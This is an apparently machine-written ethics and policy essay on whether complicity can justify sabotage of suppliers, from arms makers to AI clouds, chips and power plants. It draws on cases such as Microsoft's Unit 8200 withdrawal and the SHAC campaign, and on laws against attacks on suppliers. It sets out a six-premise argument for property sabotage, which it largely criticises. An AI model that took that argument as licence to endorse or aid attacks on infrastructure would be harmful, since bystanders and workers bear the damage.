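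Her example works because all ten know about the trapped person. Frowe accepts that knowledge matters. She contrasts a shop assistant who sells a gun that someone later uses in a robbery with a friend who lends the robber a gun to use in the robbery. The maker of the custom motor is like the friend, and the chip maker is usually like the shop assistant.

### Must the supplier make a difference?

Bazargan tries to escape Lazar's dilemma by making liability depend on people's roles. He imagines a lookout at a bank robbery who falls asleep and contributes nothing. The robbers are about to kill witnesses and will abandon the plan only if the lookout is shot and falls into the street. Bazargan thinks shooting her is permissible because she agreed to take part. In his view, soldiers can be liable for the same reason, but a taxpayer's role is too marginal to make him liable to be killed. Bazargan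 (2017) also argues, in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, that war profiteers can be liable even if they did not causally contribute to the war.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the opposite view, on the grounds that holding people accountable for an event normally assumes that their actions help explain it. Without this link, it is unclear what responsibility is for. Carolina Sartorio argues in a post for Justice Everywhere (2020) that causation doesn't come in degrees. If she is right, McMahan and Fabre need another way to explain why a small supplier is less liable than a large one.

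A company may be to blame even if its goods went unused, but destroying those goods, like shooting the lookout, could prevent harm only by changing what other people do. McMahan thinks such cases need a stronger justification. He distinguishes harming someone to remove the threat they pose from using them to prevent a threat in some other way, and suggests that a person may have to be culpable, not merely responsible, before it is permissible to kill them in the second way. By analogy, burning one supplier's warehouse to frighten the others would need a stronger justification than destroying missiles that are about to be fired.

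### The argument for sabotage

The strongest argument for damaging an enabling facility combines responsibility with the ordinary limits on self-defence:

1. Someone is committing a grave wrong or is about to.
2. The supplier knowingly contributes to it.
3. Nothing less harmful would prevent as much of the wrong.
4. Damaging the facility would probably prevent a substantial part of it.
5. The damage would injure nobody, and any losses to innocent people would be small compared with the harm prevented.
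6. No court, vote or other fair procedure could stop the supply in time.

If all six are true, it is permissible to damage the facility. The argument gives no permission to attack the people who work there.

In an extreme case, helping to cause a harm can plausibly make a supplier's property fair to attack. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied the poison gas used at Auschwitz and, the court found, he knew what it was for. Few people would condemn a resistance fighter who destroyed a shipment of that gas. Even so, the fighter would have had to consider how soon a replacement would arrive.

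Attackers in less extreme cases can easily overestimate how strong the whole argument is. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent (0.8^6). In practice the premises aren't fully independent, and a person may sometimes act without being certain, but confidence in each premise doesn't justify the same confidence in the conclusion.

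People on opposite sides of a war may each think the other side's suppliers are helping to commit a grave wrong. The Litton bombers also had to weigh damage that was certain, and a risk to people nearby, against the possibility of nuclear war. Nobody knew how likely that war was, and one factory's parts might not have affected it.

The supplier's knowledge can change. A chip company may not know at first that its products go into missiles, but it loses that excuse if campaigners send it good evidence and it refuses to look. An accusation without evidence doesn't remove the excuse. Knowledge is also spread unevenly inside a company. A cleaner may know nothing about the contracts her directors have read, but she could still lose her job after a fire.

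Necessity is hard to establish because it requires comparing the attack with everything else the attackers could have tried. One failed petition doesn't show that strikes, lawsuits, leaks to journalists or pressure on licensing officials would also fail. These may be slower than sabotage, but governments sometimes stop supplies themselves, as Britain did when it suspended some arms licences for Israel. An attack that made such a decision less likely might prevent less harm than doing nothing.

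Damaging property without hurting anyone is also harder than it sounds. The bombers who killed Robert Fassnacht in Madison and those who injured ten people in Toronto had meant only to damage buildings. Setting a fire or a bomb puts people at risk even if nobody dies, so it would be misleading to judge the act only by the property damage.

Damaging property can also terrorise people. The activist who damaged cars at people's homes during the SHAC campaign didn't touch the owners, but one owner never went back to work. The cars contributed nothing to animal testing, so damaging them could work only by frightening people.

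A strong reason not to kill a company's workers may do little to protect the company's money. Adil Ahmad Haque argues that civilians who contribute to unjust killings without directly taking part are not liable to be killed, a view that Frowe (2019) disputes in *Civilian Liability*. One of Haque's reasons is that nobody has to give up their life to avoid contributing indirectly, so they can't lose their right to life by doing so. But a company can reasonably be expected to give up a profitable contract to avoid helping to kill people.

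Haque's reasoning also suggests a limit on damage to property. Suppose the company ought to give up a contract worth £2 million a year. Burning down its £50 million factory would then take far more from the owners than they were obliged to give up. A defender of sabotage could reply that when many lives are at stake, the company should accept even the loss of its factory. That is plausible if losing the factory would save those lives.

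### "If I don't supply it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His examples include a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. Glover is sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right, so he can't simply declare the excuse irrelevant.

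He first separates it from the weaker excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of any single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) compares this with pollution, where each person's contribution is usually too small to measure.

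The principle applies well to a company that adds 1 per cent to an army's stock of motors if the army would otherwise go without them, but it doesn't work if a rival would supply the same motors the next day. For that case, Glover considers side effects. The scientist who refuses the weapons job could do something useful instead, and a principled refusal might influence colleagues. Taking the job while disapproving of it could damage the scientist's self-respect and honesty. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good consequentialist reasons to accept.

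Some people would still refuse the job, following what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian novelist said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover worries that this can become self-indulgent if other people suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. Kutz's theory gives a better reason to refuse, because by taking the job the scientist would take part in the wrong, even if refusing would change nothing.

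A supplier may be wrong to take an order even if another company would otherwise fill it immediately, since people can be blameworthy for joining in a harm they couldn't have prevented. But the case for damaging the supplier's factory depends on preventing harm, and that case is undermined if another company would fill the order anyway.

If nobody could replace the supplier, it can't excuse itself by saying that another company would have stepped in, and sabotage is more likely to succeed. But people who rely on the same factory for harmless purposes then also have the most to lose, because they can't find a substitute either.

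When a supplier drops out, others usually replace only part of what it provided. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, points out that when one person fills another's job, someone else has to fill the job they left, and so on down a chain. The same can happen with contracts, if a rival that takes over the missile order has less capacity for its existing customers. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, adds that a skilled job may go unfilled when someone turns it down. So neither a supplier nor a saboteur can assume that a substitute will, or won't, be available.

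A saboteur can find some hope in Glover's idea of a spiral. A falling currency can lose buyers because it has already lost buyers, and suppliers might likewise abandon a customer because others have left. But Glover warns that people often can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. And when a supplier is forced out rather than refusing on principle, other companies learn that the contract is dangerous, and they may take it once they feel safe.

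### Malm and Delmas on breaking the law

Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) makes the best-known recent case for damaging property. Malm argues that decades of peaceful climate protest failed to stop emissions from rising, and that movements people remember as peaceful often had a militant wing. The British suffragettes, for example, smashed windows and set fire to buildings. Malm accepts that destroying property is a kind of violence but thinks it is much less serious than violence against people, because an object can't suffer. He opposes killing, and would target the luxury emissions of the rich before emissions from things poor people need to live.

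Malm is right that property isn't sacred. Most people would approve of breaking a car window to save a trapped child. His argument also fits enabling facilities, since a pipeline does much of its harm through the fuel that other people burn. His historical argument is weaker, because nobody can test whether the suffragettes would have won without breaking windows, and a movement can succeed despite its militants. The largest experiment on extreme climate protest found that it reduced support for the cause.

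Candice Delmas answers the objection that sabotage is wrong simply because it is illegal. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that reasons philosophers often give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice. She defends some "uncivil" disobedience, including secret or destructive acts by people who try to avoid arrest. This goes beyond John Rawls's influential model of civil disobedience, in which protesters act openly and non-violently and accept the legal consequences.

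Delmas's argument is strongest where a law protects a serious injustice and the victims have no other help. A duty to rescue people can't depend entirely on whether the authorities approve. But rescuers usually see the danger themselves and have good reason to think they can end it, while someone who damages a component factory usually learns of the danger through several layers of reports and has to guess what the army will do next. Delmas doesn't defend sabotage in general, and she expects people who break the law to respect others' basic interests.

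### Who gets to decide?

In a democracy, people disagree about which wars are just and which customers a company should refuse. A vote or a court case gives opponents a chance to answer. Saboteurs deny them that chance by imposing their own judgement on everyone else.

The victims of a distant war have a strong objection to the claim that democratic approval excuses the supplier, because they had no vote in the country that supplied the missiles. A majority can't make it right to help kill foreigners just by voting for it. But this doesn't show that a few self-appointed saboteurs are entitled to act for the victims, who may never have asked them to and may disagree about what would help.

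Someone who believes that abortion is murder could use the same six premises against a company that supplies clinics. A defender of sabotage can reply that it is permitted only for people who are right that the act they oppose is wrong. Glover describes a similar argument by the philosopher David Lyons, that asking "what if everyone did that?" adds nothing once the description of the act includes every relevant fact. But people can follow the rule "do this if you are right" only by relying on their own belief that they are right.

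Those beliefs are sometimes wrong. Palestine Action said that the aircraft it damaged at Brize Norton refuelled Israeli fighters, which can't take fuel from them. The arsonists at Meudon accused Equinix of complicity in a war, but the account of their accusation contains no evidence linking that campus to the war. Governments and courts also make mistakes, but a court has to hear the accused before ruling. A supplier usually gets no chance to correct a clandestine group before it attacks, and fire damage is much harder to reverse than a boycott.

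Even saboteurs who hit their intended target can't control who bears the losses. A company may pass its losses on to insurers, who spread them among other customers. The directors who signed the contract may keep their salaries while hourly workers lose shifts. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who may be liable, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to everyone else. An attack could do proportionate harm to the owners and still fail the wide test because of what it did to others. The Lichterfelde blackout affected 74 care homes, whose residents had no part in the harms the attackers described.

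If harming bystanders were ever justified, the saboteurs would still owe them compensation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a locked cabin and burning the owner's furniture for warmth. The hiker acts permissibly but should pay for the furniture afterwards. Members of a secret group can hardly compensate thousands of households without revealing who they are.

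## Which AI suppliers could this reasoning reach?

AI models run on chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Cloud companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and rent out computing time and storage, so most organisations that use AI never own the machines. Electricity powers the chips and the equipment that cools them. Developers need all of this to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers for weeks or months until it performs well. Customers also need it whenever they use the finished model.

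If an army uses AI in a war, an opponent of the war can accuse all of these suppliers of helping, but the accusation is much stronger against some than others. A company that rents computing to an army knows its customer and can close the account. A chip maker may not know who ended up with its chips, and an electricity company usually can't tell whose computers use its power.

### What do armies buy from cloud companies?

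The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle dates from December 2022. An official account, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022), quotes John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, as saying the service would reach from the continental United States to troops on a ship or "a small coral atoll".

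The contract lets the Pentagon order services as it needs them, up to a total of $9 billion. It had ordered roughly $1.7 billion of services by July 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Expands JWCC Next to Include Nontraditional Cloud and AI Vendors* (2025), and the US Navy was still announcing new orders in June 2026 (DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026)). The programme manager, Alee Long, told a conference in 2026 that the Pentagon had placed more than 200 orders and that most of the work was at two security levels, which cover sensitive unclassified data and secret data (AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*). A security level reflects the damage a leak would do, so it is a poor guide to what the computing is for. Secret data could concern a planned air raid or the navy's stock of spare propellers.

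So the four companies know that they supply armed forces that fight wars, and they could hardly be surprised that some of their work supports combat, though they may not know which work.

Any one of the four would be fairly easy to replace for new orders, because the other three already compete for them. Moving existing work would be harder. Long said that cloud companies had to build the capacity to work at the higher security levels, which the commercial market had never offered. The Pentagon now plans a successor, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, that will include smaller companies as well as large ones. That would make each supplier easier to replace and also give opponents of American wars more companies to accuse.

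Project Nimbus is an Israeli government contract with Google and Amazon, initially for seven years, to move data from government agencies, security services and military units onto the two companies' clouds. Biddle (2024), in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*, reported that the defence ministry and the military were customers, and that the government also required leading arms makers to buy cloud services through the contract.

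According to a +972 Magazine investigation republished by The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks the companies' terms of service. If so, the companies didn't yet know what Israel would do when they gave up the usual way of dropping a customer. That doesn't excuse them, because they chose to sign. They could also break the contract and accept the consequences, though a company that has promised not to interfere is unlikely to look for reasons to break it.

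### Why did Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit?

Microsoft also supplied the Israeli military, and its terms allowed it to stop. In May 2025, after months of complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

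On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibited this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services to a unit" of Israel's Ministry of Defense. These included specific cloud storage and AI services.

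That was a narrow withdrawal, because Microsoft stopped a use that broke its rules but kept the ministry as a customer. Smith said the company would go on protecting Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states that the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation.

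The investigation also shows roughly what a cloud company can find out. Nobody opened the ministry's files, out of respect for customers' privacy. The lawyers read Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and found enough evidence to act on for parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody examined what the data contained. Microsoft's inquiry therefore can't confirm or refute what sources from Unit 8200 had told reporters, which was that the military used the calls to plan air strikes.

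Some Microsoft staff may have known much more than headquarters did. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, describes engineers in Israel, some of them former members of the unit, adapting Azure to the unit's needs. IHRB thinks the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people told the investigators the least.

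Microsoft came under several kinds of pressure before the decision. In July 2025, 60 shareholders with a combined stake of more than $80 million asked the company to assess whether customers were misusing its technology, according to the campaign group AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. In August, current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters. IHRB credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, and says the servers' location exposed Microsoft to European privacy law. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft said it couldn't access.

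I would not dismiss the employees' part so quickly. Their complaints had produced the first review, and Smith said only that the newspaper had relied "in part" on sources outside the company.

None of these accounts attributes the decision to sabotage. The company changed course because reporters produced specific evidence of conduct that its own rules already banned, and it is much larger than any company that SHAC or Palestine Action drove away. This is evidence against the claim that only damage will change a supplier's behavior, at least when the supplier can switch off a service. But it is only one case, and few campaigns will have sources inside an intelligence agency.

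It is much less certain that the withdrawal protected any Palestinians. A *Guardian* report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so it isn't clear that the transfer to Amazon happened. If it did, a rival replaced most of what Microsoft took away, as other motor makers did in the earlier example. Peaceful pressure can fail for the same reason as an attack, because another supplier can step in, but it doesn't burn buildings or injure guards.

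The accusation continued after the partial withdrawal. In August 2026 the organisers of the encampment were still calling on Microsoft to cut all its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### What if the army objects?

Microsoft's customer seems to have gone elsewhere with little dispute. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, met more resistance from the Pentagon, with which it had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in early 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors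 in their Pentagon work.

The courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because the government relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

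Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. On 1 May DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including all four JWCC providers, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". It is unclear from the announcement whether any of them negotiated their own limits. A supplier that sets conditions can therefore lose the customer, be penalised and see competitors take the work. Campaigners who judge companies only by whether they have military contracts would not distinguish a company that accepts any lawful use from one that refuses some.

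### Does a chip maker answer for chips it has sold?

A chip maker has most of its influence before the sale, when it can refuse an order or ask who will use the chips. After the sale, the chips may change hands several times. One company designs the chip, another manufactures it, a third builds it into a server, and a cloud company may rent the server to hundreds of customers. The designer can later withhold repairs and software updates, but chips it has already delivered keep working.

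Some chip companies also deal with armies directly. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, is one of the eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon's announcement of the May deals. Nvidia knows about its agreement and might be able to end it, but its chips would remain in other companies' data centres, where much of the military's AI may run.

Export rules make it harder for a seller to plead ignorance. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, partly because of their possible military uses. Sellers must find out who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and can't ignore obvious warning signs. A company that ships to an army under a licence knows it is supplying that army, and the licence shows only that the company's government approved the sale. Critics of the war may see that government as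 part of the problem. Britain, for example, exempted most F-35 parts when it suspended other arms licences for Israel.

Resale can weaken or strengthen the accusation, depending on whether the manufacturer was deceived or should have known. If a smuggler forges documents and sends the chips to a banned buyer, the manufacturer is a victim of the fraud. If a trading firm with three employees suddenly orders thousands of advanced processors and the manufacturer asks no questions, it has no good excuse for not knowing, which is enough for complicity on Lepora and Goodin's account. Most real cases probably fall between these, and outsiders rarely see the correspondence that would settle them. A buyer can also avoid the export problem by renting chips in another country. The cloud company then has a better chance than the chip maker of noticing who is using them.

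The most advanced AI chips are hard to replace, since few companies can make them and a new factory takes years to build. But an interruption in production would leave every installed chip running, so this scarcity helps the functional attacker less than it might seem. Governments can also get new chips ahead of other buyers. American law, for example, lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before civilian ones. Hospitals, universities and small firms would probably feel a shortage well before an army did.

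### Can anyone trace electricity to a war?

Nobody can direct electricity from one power station on a shared grid to a particular computer. Suppose a grid supplies 10,000 megawatts, a data centre draws 100, and an army uses 5 per cent of the data centre's computing. The army's work then accounts for 5 megawatts, or 0.05 per cent of the grid's supply. If one station stops, others normally produce more and the data centre keeps running.

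A technology company may sign a contract to buy all the output of a wind farm hundreds of miles away. The contract links the two financially, and the promised income may be why the wind farm was built, but the electricity still goes into the common supply. Network companies have even less choice about whom they help, because they usually have a legal duty to serve any lawful customer who pays, so they can't drop a data centre because they dislike one of its tenants.

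If the plant in the example produced 100 megawatts for a single data centre, the army's share would be 5 per cent of its output, a hundred times the share on the grid. The owner would know the customer, would have negotiated the terms and could decline to renew the contract. It still wouldn't know what the computers were doing, and the other 95 per cent of its power would support other people's work. The data centre could replace the plant more easily if it also had a grid connection.

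Complaints about energy and AI, like those of the Lichterfelde attackers, are often about electricity use or pollution rather than a war. A gas-fired plant causes the same pollution whether the data centre it powers is used to choose bombing targets or recommend films. A climate activist who attacked the plant would therefore be doing direct targeting, because the plant itself causes the pollution.

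### Are suppliers to blame for a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

Some people fear that AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody will be able to control and that could kill everyone. Training the largest models takes vast amounts of computing, so on this view the companies that provide it are helping to bring about human extinction.

The least controversial step in the argument is that AI developers depend on computing. Someone who accuses the suppliers also has to believe that more computing will produce AI far more capable than people, that its developers will fail to control it, and that nobody will stop it in time. Researchers disagree about all three claims. The developers don't want a catastrophe, and many say they are working to prevent one, so the supplier isn't knowingly serving a customer who means to do harm.

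Even someone who thinks the danger is very high would need a reason to expect that harming a supplier would reduce it. Several companies and governments are competing to build advanced AI, so delaying one could give the lead to a less careful competitor, or persuade a government to move the work into a secret military programme. Damage to a data centre could also interrupt AI safety research.

An attack might prevent the catastrophe, but it might also make it more likely, and the attacker has no reliable way to tell which chance is bigger. This weakens an argument that defenders of an attack might make, that even a tiny chance of saving everyone outweighs any amount of broken machinery.

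Campaigners who want to pause AI development have publicly rejected violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the April 2026 attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said that he had never had a role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though its moderators had warned him about one. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder and published the 2023 open letter that inspired the group's name. Its *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

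Stop AI, a separate group that has used civil disobedience against OpenAI, also says it is committed to non-violence. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the suspect once asked on the group's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped taking part when the answer was yes. In November 2025, however, callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. During a dispute with other members, he had also reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

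Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. This is a reasonable worry about how campaigners talk, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false, and if they were true, people would have to warn the public somehow. In the same article, Lubrano distinguished people who want to destroy technology from those who want to regulate or pause it. PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful campaigns give frightened people something better to do than act alone. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in it being true.

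### How direct is the step from arms to AI?

Veilleux-Lepage's claim that this reasoning transfers directly from arms to AI is strongest for a contractor that writes targeting software for one army. Like the Litton plant, the contractor makes something for a known military purpose, and it can't point to thousands of civilian customers. The claim also fits a cloud built for an army fairly closely.

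It is also reasonable to predict that some attackers will believe the claim. The Meudon arson and Iran's strikes on Amazon suggest that attackers don't need to know what happens inside a supplier's buildings to target them.

This reasoning is much weaker as a description of who actually enables the harm. The Litton bombers knew which building made the guidance parts, but an army's software may run in any of a cloud company's data centres and move overnight. An attacker who starts from complicity therefore often has little to go on except the company's name, and the choice of a particular building becomes closer to symbolic targeting. A cloud company can also disable an account, whereas an arms maker can't recall a missile, so there is more room for pressure that harms nobody. Veilleux-Lepage doesn't mention chip makers or electricity suppliers in that sentence, though elsewhere in the article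 he suggests that SHAC's methods could spread to power utilities. Most chip makers and electricity suppliers would have only a very weak connection to any particular act of war.

| Kind of supplier | Harm it might enable | What it can know and control | Can it leave one customer? | How replaceable is it? | Who else depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI software | Targeting or surveillance | Knows the purpose; may control updates | Yes, but the government may penalise it | Depends on how specialised the software is | Few people outside the military |
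| Cloud built for an army | Targeting, surveillance, logistics | Knows the customer, but perhaps not each task | Yes, unless it has signed away the right | Easier for new work than for existing secret systems | Mostly the military and its contractors |
| Shared commercial cloud | The same, in a small part of the service | Can see accounts and usage, but may not look at content | Yes, often quickly | Often high, since customers can move data | Hospitals, banks, shops and many others |
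| Advanced AI chips | Training and running military AI | Knows the first buyer; has little control after the sale | It can refuse future orders | Low for new chips, but old ones keep working | Almost everyone who uses AI |
| Electricity from a shared grid | Powering data centres | Can't link its power to one use | Network companies usually can't | High, since other power stations can produce more | Everyone on the grid |
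| Power plant for one data centre | Powering that data centre | Knows the site, but not what it computes | Yes, within the contract | Depends on the site's grid connection | All the data centre's users |

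## What can governments and suppliers do, and at what cost?

Britain and the United States already have laws specifically against attacks on suppliers, but they cover only the suppliers of laboratories and other businesses that use animals. Both countries passed them while SHAC was driving companies to cut ties with Huntingdon. In the last three months of 2004, 42 companies cut their links with animal research providers, according to industry figures in CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005).

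### How far do the animal research laws reach?

Section 145 of Britain's *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* makes it a crime to put unlawful pressure on one company so that it stops dealing with another. The offender must intend to harm an animal research organisation, and must commit or threaten either a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass) that causes a loss. The contract need not be with the research organisation itself. For example, activists commit the offence if they slash a caterer's tyres to make it stop dealing with a laundry that washes an animal laboratory's coats, provided they intend to harm the laboratory.

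Section 146 makes it an offence to threaten people because of their connection with a laboratory. These people include employees, landlords, investors, suppliers, the suppliers' own suppliers, and the friends and relatives of all of them. That would include someone like the 72-year-old man whose only link with Huntingdon was that his brother was a director. The offences in sections 145 and 146 each carry up to five years in prison. Neither applies to trade disputes, and persuading a company to break a contract is not enough on its own for an offence under section 145.

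The U.S. *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) protects more kinds of business, because an "animal enterprise" can be a farm, a zoo, a pet shop or a circus. It covers damage to the property of anyone with a "connection to, relationship with, or transactions with" such an enterprise, and conduct that makes people reasonably fear death or serious injury. The maximum sentence rises with the economic damage, from one year for the least serious cases to 20 years for losses above $1 million. Lost profits count as economic damage unless they result from a lawful boycott.

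In the first contested trial under section 145, prosecutors accused seven people of conspiring against Sequani, a laboratory in Herefordshire, by putting pressure on firms such as its accountants and couriers. The jury convicted only Sean Kirtley, who maintained the campaign's website, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years. Newton recalls in *Off balance* that the evidence in the four-month trial included one small broken window and a security guard's hurt thumb. Critics put the cost of the police operation at £4 million or more, according to The Register (2008).

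The Court of Appeal quashed Kirtley's conviction in 2009 because nobody had explained to the jury who he could have conspired with if his co-defendants were innocent. The offence remained law, but Newton thought it "almost certainly a mistake". He argued that older crimes such as blackmail were enough for serious cases, and the blackmail convictions of SHAC's founders support his argument. He also objected that people who committed the same minor offence for any other cause would face a far lighter sentence.

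American prosecutors didn't need the 2006 Act to convict SHAC's American branch either. The jury reached its verdict almost nine months before the Act became law, under an older version that covered only property used by the animal enterprise itself. In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), available from the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and ruled that the jury could treat attacks on Huntingdon's partners as evidence of a plot against Huntingdon. Prosecutors had charged the harassment of the partners' employees separately, under laws on stalking and abusive telephone calls.

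The judges also had to separate SHAC's speech from its crimes. They held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protected SHAC when it reported past attacks and even when it republished a list of "terror tactics". The protection did not cover telling supporters when and how to overwhelm a company's computers, or displaying photographs of Brian Cass's injuries to frighten the next target.

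Joshua Harper's conviction is harder to defend. The court in *United States v. Fullmer* agreed that his own conduct was not illegal, but it allowed the jury to use his speeches as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy. He received three years in prison. Judge Fisher, who dissented, accepted most of the majority's constitutional reasoning but thought the government hadn't proved the main conspiracy.

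The 2006 Act exempts peaceful picketing, so the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (AETA)* goes too far in accusing the law's drafters of trying to eradicate activists' right to free speech. But Harper's case shows that an activist who stays within the law can still go to prison if a jury decides that he shared the aims of people who broke it.

### Could the same laws cover AI suppliers?

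There seems to be no bill yet that would copy either statute for AI suppliers, but British ministers might not need one. Section 149 of the 2005 Act lets them extend the offences by order to protect another kind of organisation, if there has been a series of acts against it that would have broken section 145 or 146 had the victim been an animal laboratory. A few fires set at a data centre's contractors to make them stop working for it might meet that condition.

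However, the British government used a broader law when it wanted more protection for laboratories. Section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* makes it an offence to deliberately or recklessly interfere with key national infrastructure. On 12 February 2026, new regulations added the life sciences sector to a list that already included transport and energy sites, according to Bates Wells, a law firm acting for campaigners who want to challenge the change in court. According to the government's memorandum, quoted by Wokingham Borough Council, companies thought existing powers "did not go far enough".

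| | Britain, 2005 Act | United States, 2006 Act | Britain, 2023 Act as extended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it protects | Laboratories, their partners, their partners' partners, and friends and relatives | Animal enterprises and anyone connected with them | Laboratories, drug factories and suppliers of research animals |
| What the offender does | Commits or threatens a crime or a tort | Damages property or makes someone fear death or serious injury | Stops or significantly delays the site's work |
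| Longest sentence | Five years | Life, if someone dies | One year |
| Main exceptions | Trade disputes | Lawful boycotts and protected speech | Reasonable excuse and strikes |

The 2023 Act reaches fewer business partners, but it makes the disruption itself a crime. A peaceful sit-in that blocks a laboratory's gate could therefore lead to prison. In a committee debate on the regulations, recorded in Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023* (2025), the Conservative spokesman asked why the 2005 powers weren't enough. The minister, Sarah Jones, answered that interfering with these sites had not been an offence before. She said people would remain free to protest peacefully. One Labour MP asked what would come next and where this would stop.

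AI data centres are an obvious candidate for special protection. Britain gave data centres the status of critical national infrastructure in 2024, which brings government help in an emergency but doesn't in itself make a sit-in a crime. Byline Times (2024) reported that Lord Walney, a government adviser on extremism, had proposed special protection for the arms and energy industries while he was a paid lobbyist for organisations that represented them.

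In the United States, Louisiana's legislators sent the governor a bill in June 2026 that would add theft and unauthorised entry at critical infrastructure to the crimes that can count as terrorism (LegiScan's *LA HB429* (2026)). Its effect on protesters at a data centre would depend on the state's definition of critical infrastructure, which a second bill proposed to change (the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026)).

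### Who should pay for protection?

Criminal law does little for people who have already lost power. After the Lichterfelde blackout, the association of Germany's municipal utilities, VKU, called for a national reserve of mobile generators and heating systems that could restore supply within 24 hours. Clean Energy Wire's *German utilities call for crisis electricity reserve following Berlin outage* (2026) reported that the reserve would need several hundred megawatts of capacity. VKU also wanted the authorities to study whether more connections between power lines would allow electricity to be rerouted when a line failed.

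VKU thought the government should pay. A second industry association, BDEW, suggested using the defence budget. Their member companies would otherwise have to pay, but the associations have a reasonable case. The Lichterfelde attackers opposed the whole fossil fuel economy, and the households that lost power couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a different grid.

BDEW also wanted to publish less about the grid, as did other operators of essential services, according to Table.Media's *Critical infrastructure* (2026). This could conflict with the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, which recommends making the approval process for data centres open and telling the public how much energy and water they will use. Authorities could satisfy both by publishing a site's total consumption and keeping the details of its cables private.

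Spare capacity helps users whoever the attacker is, though it weakens only the functional attacker's reason to strike.

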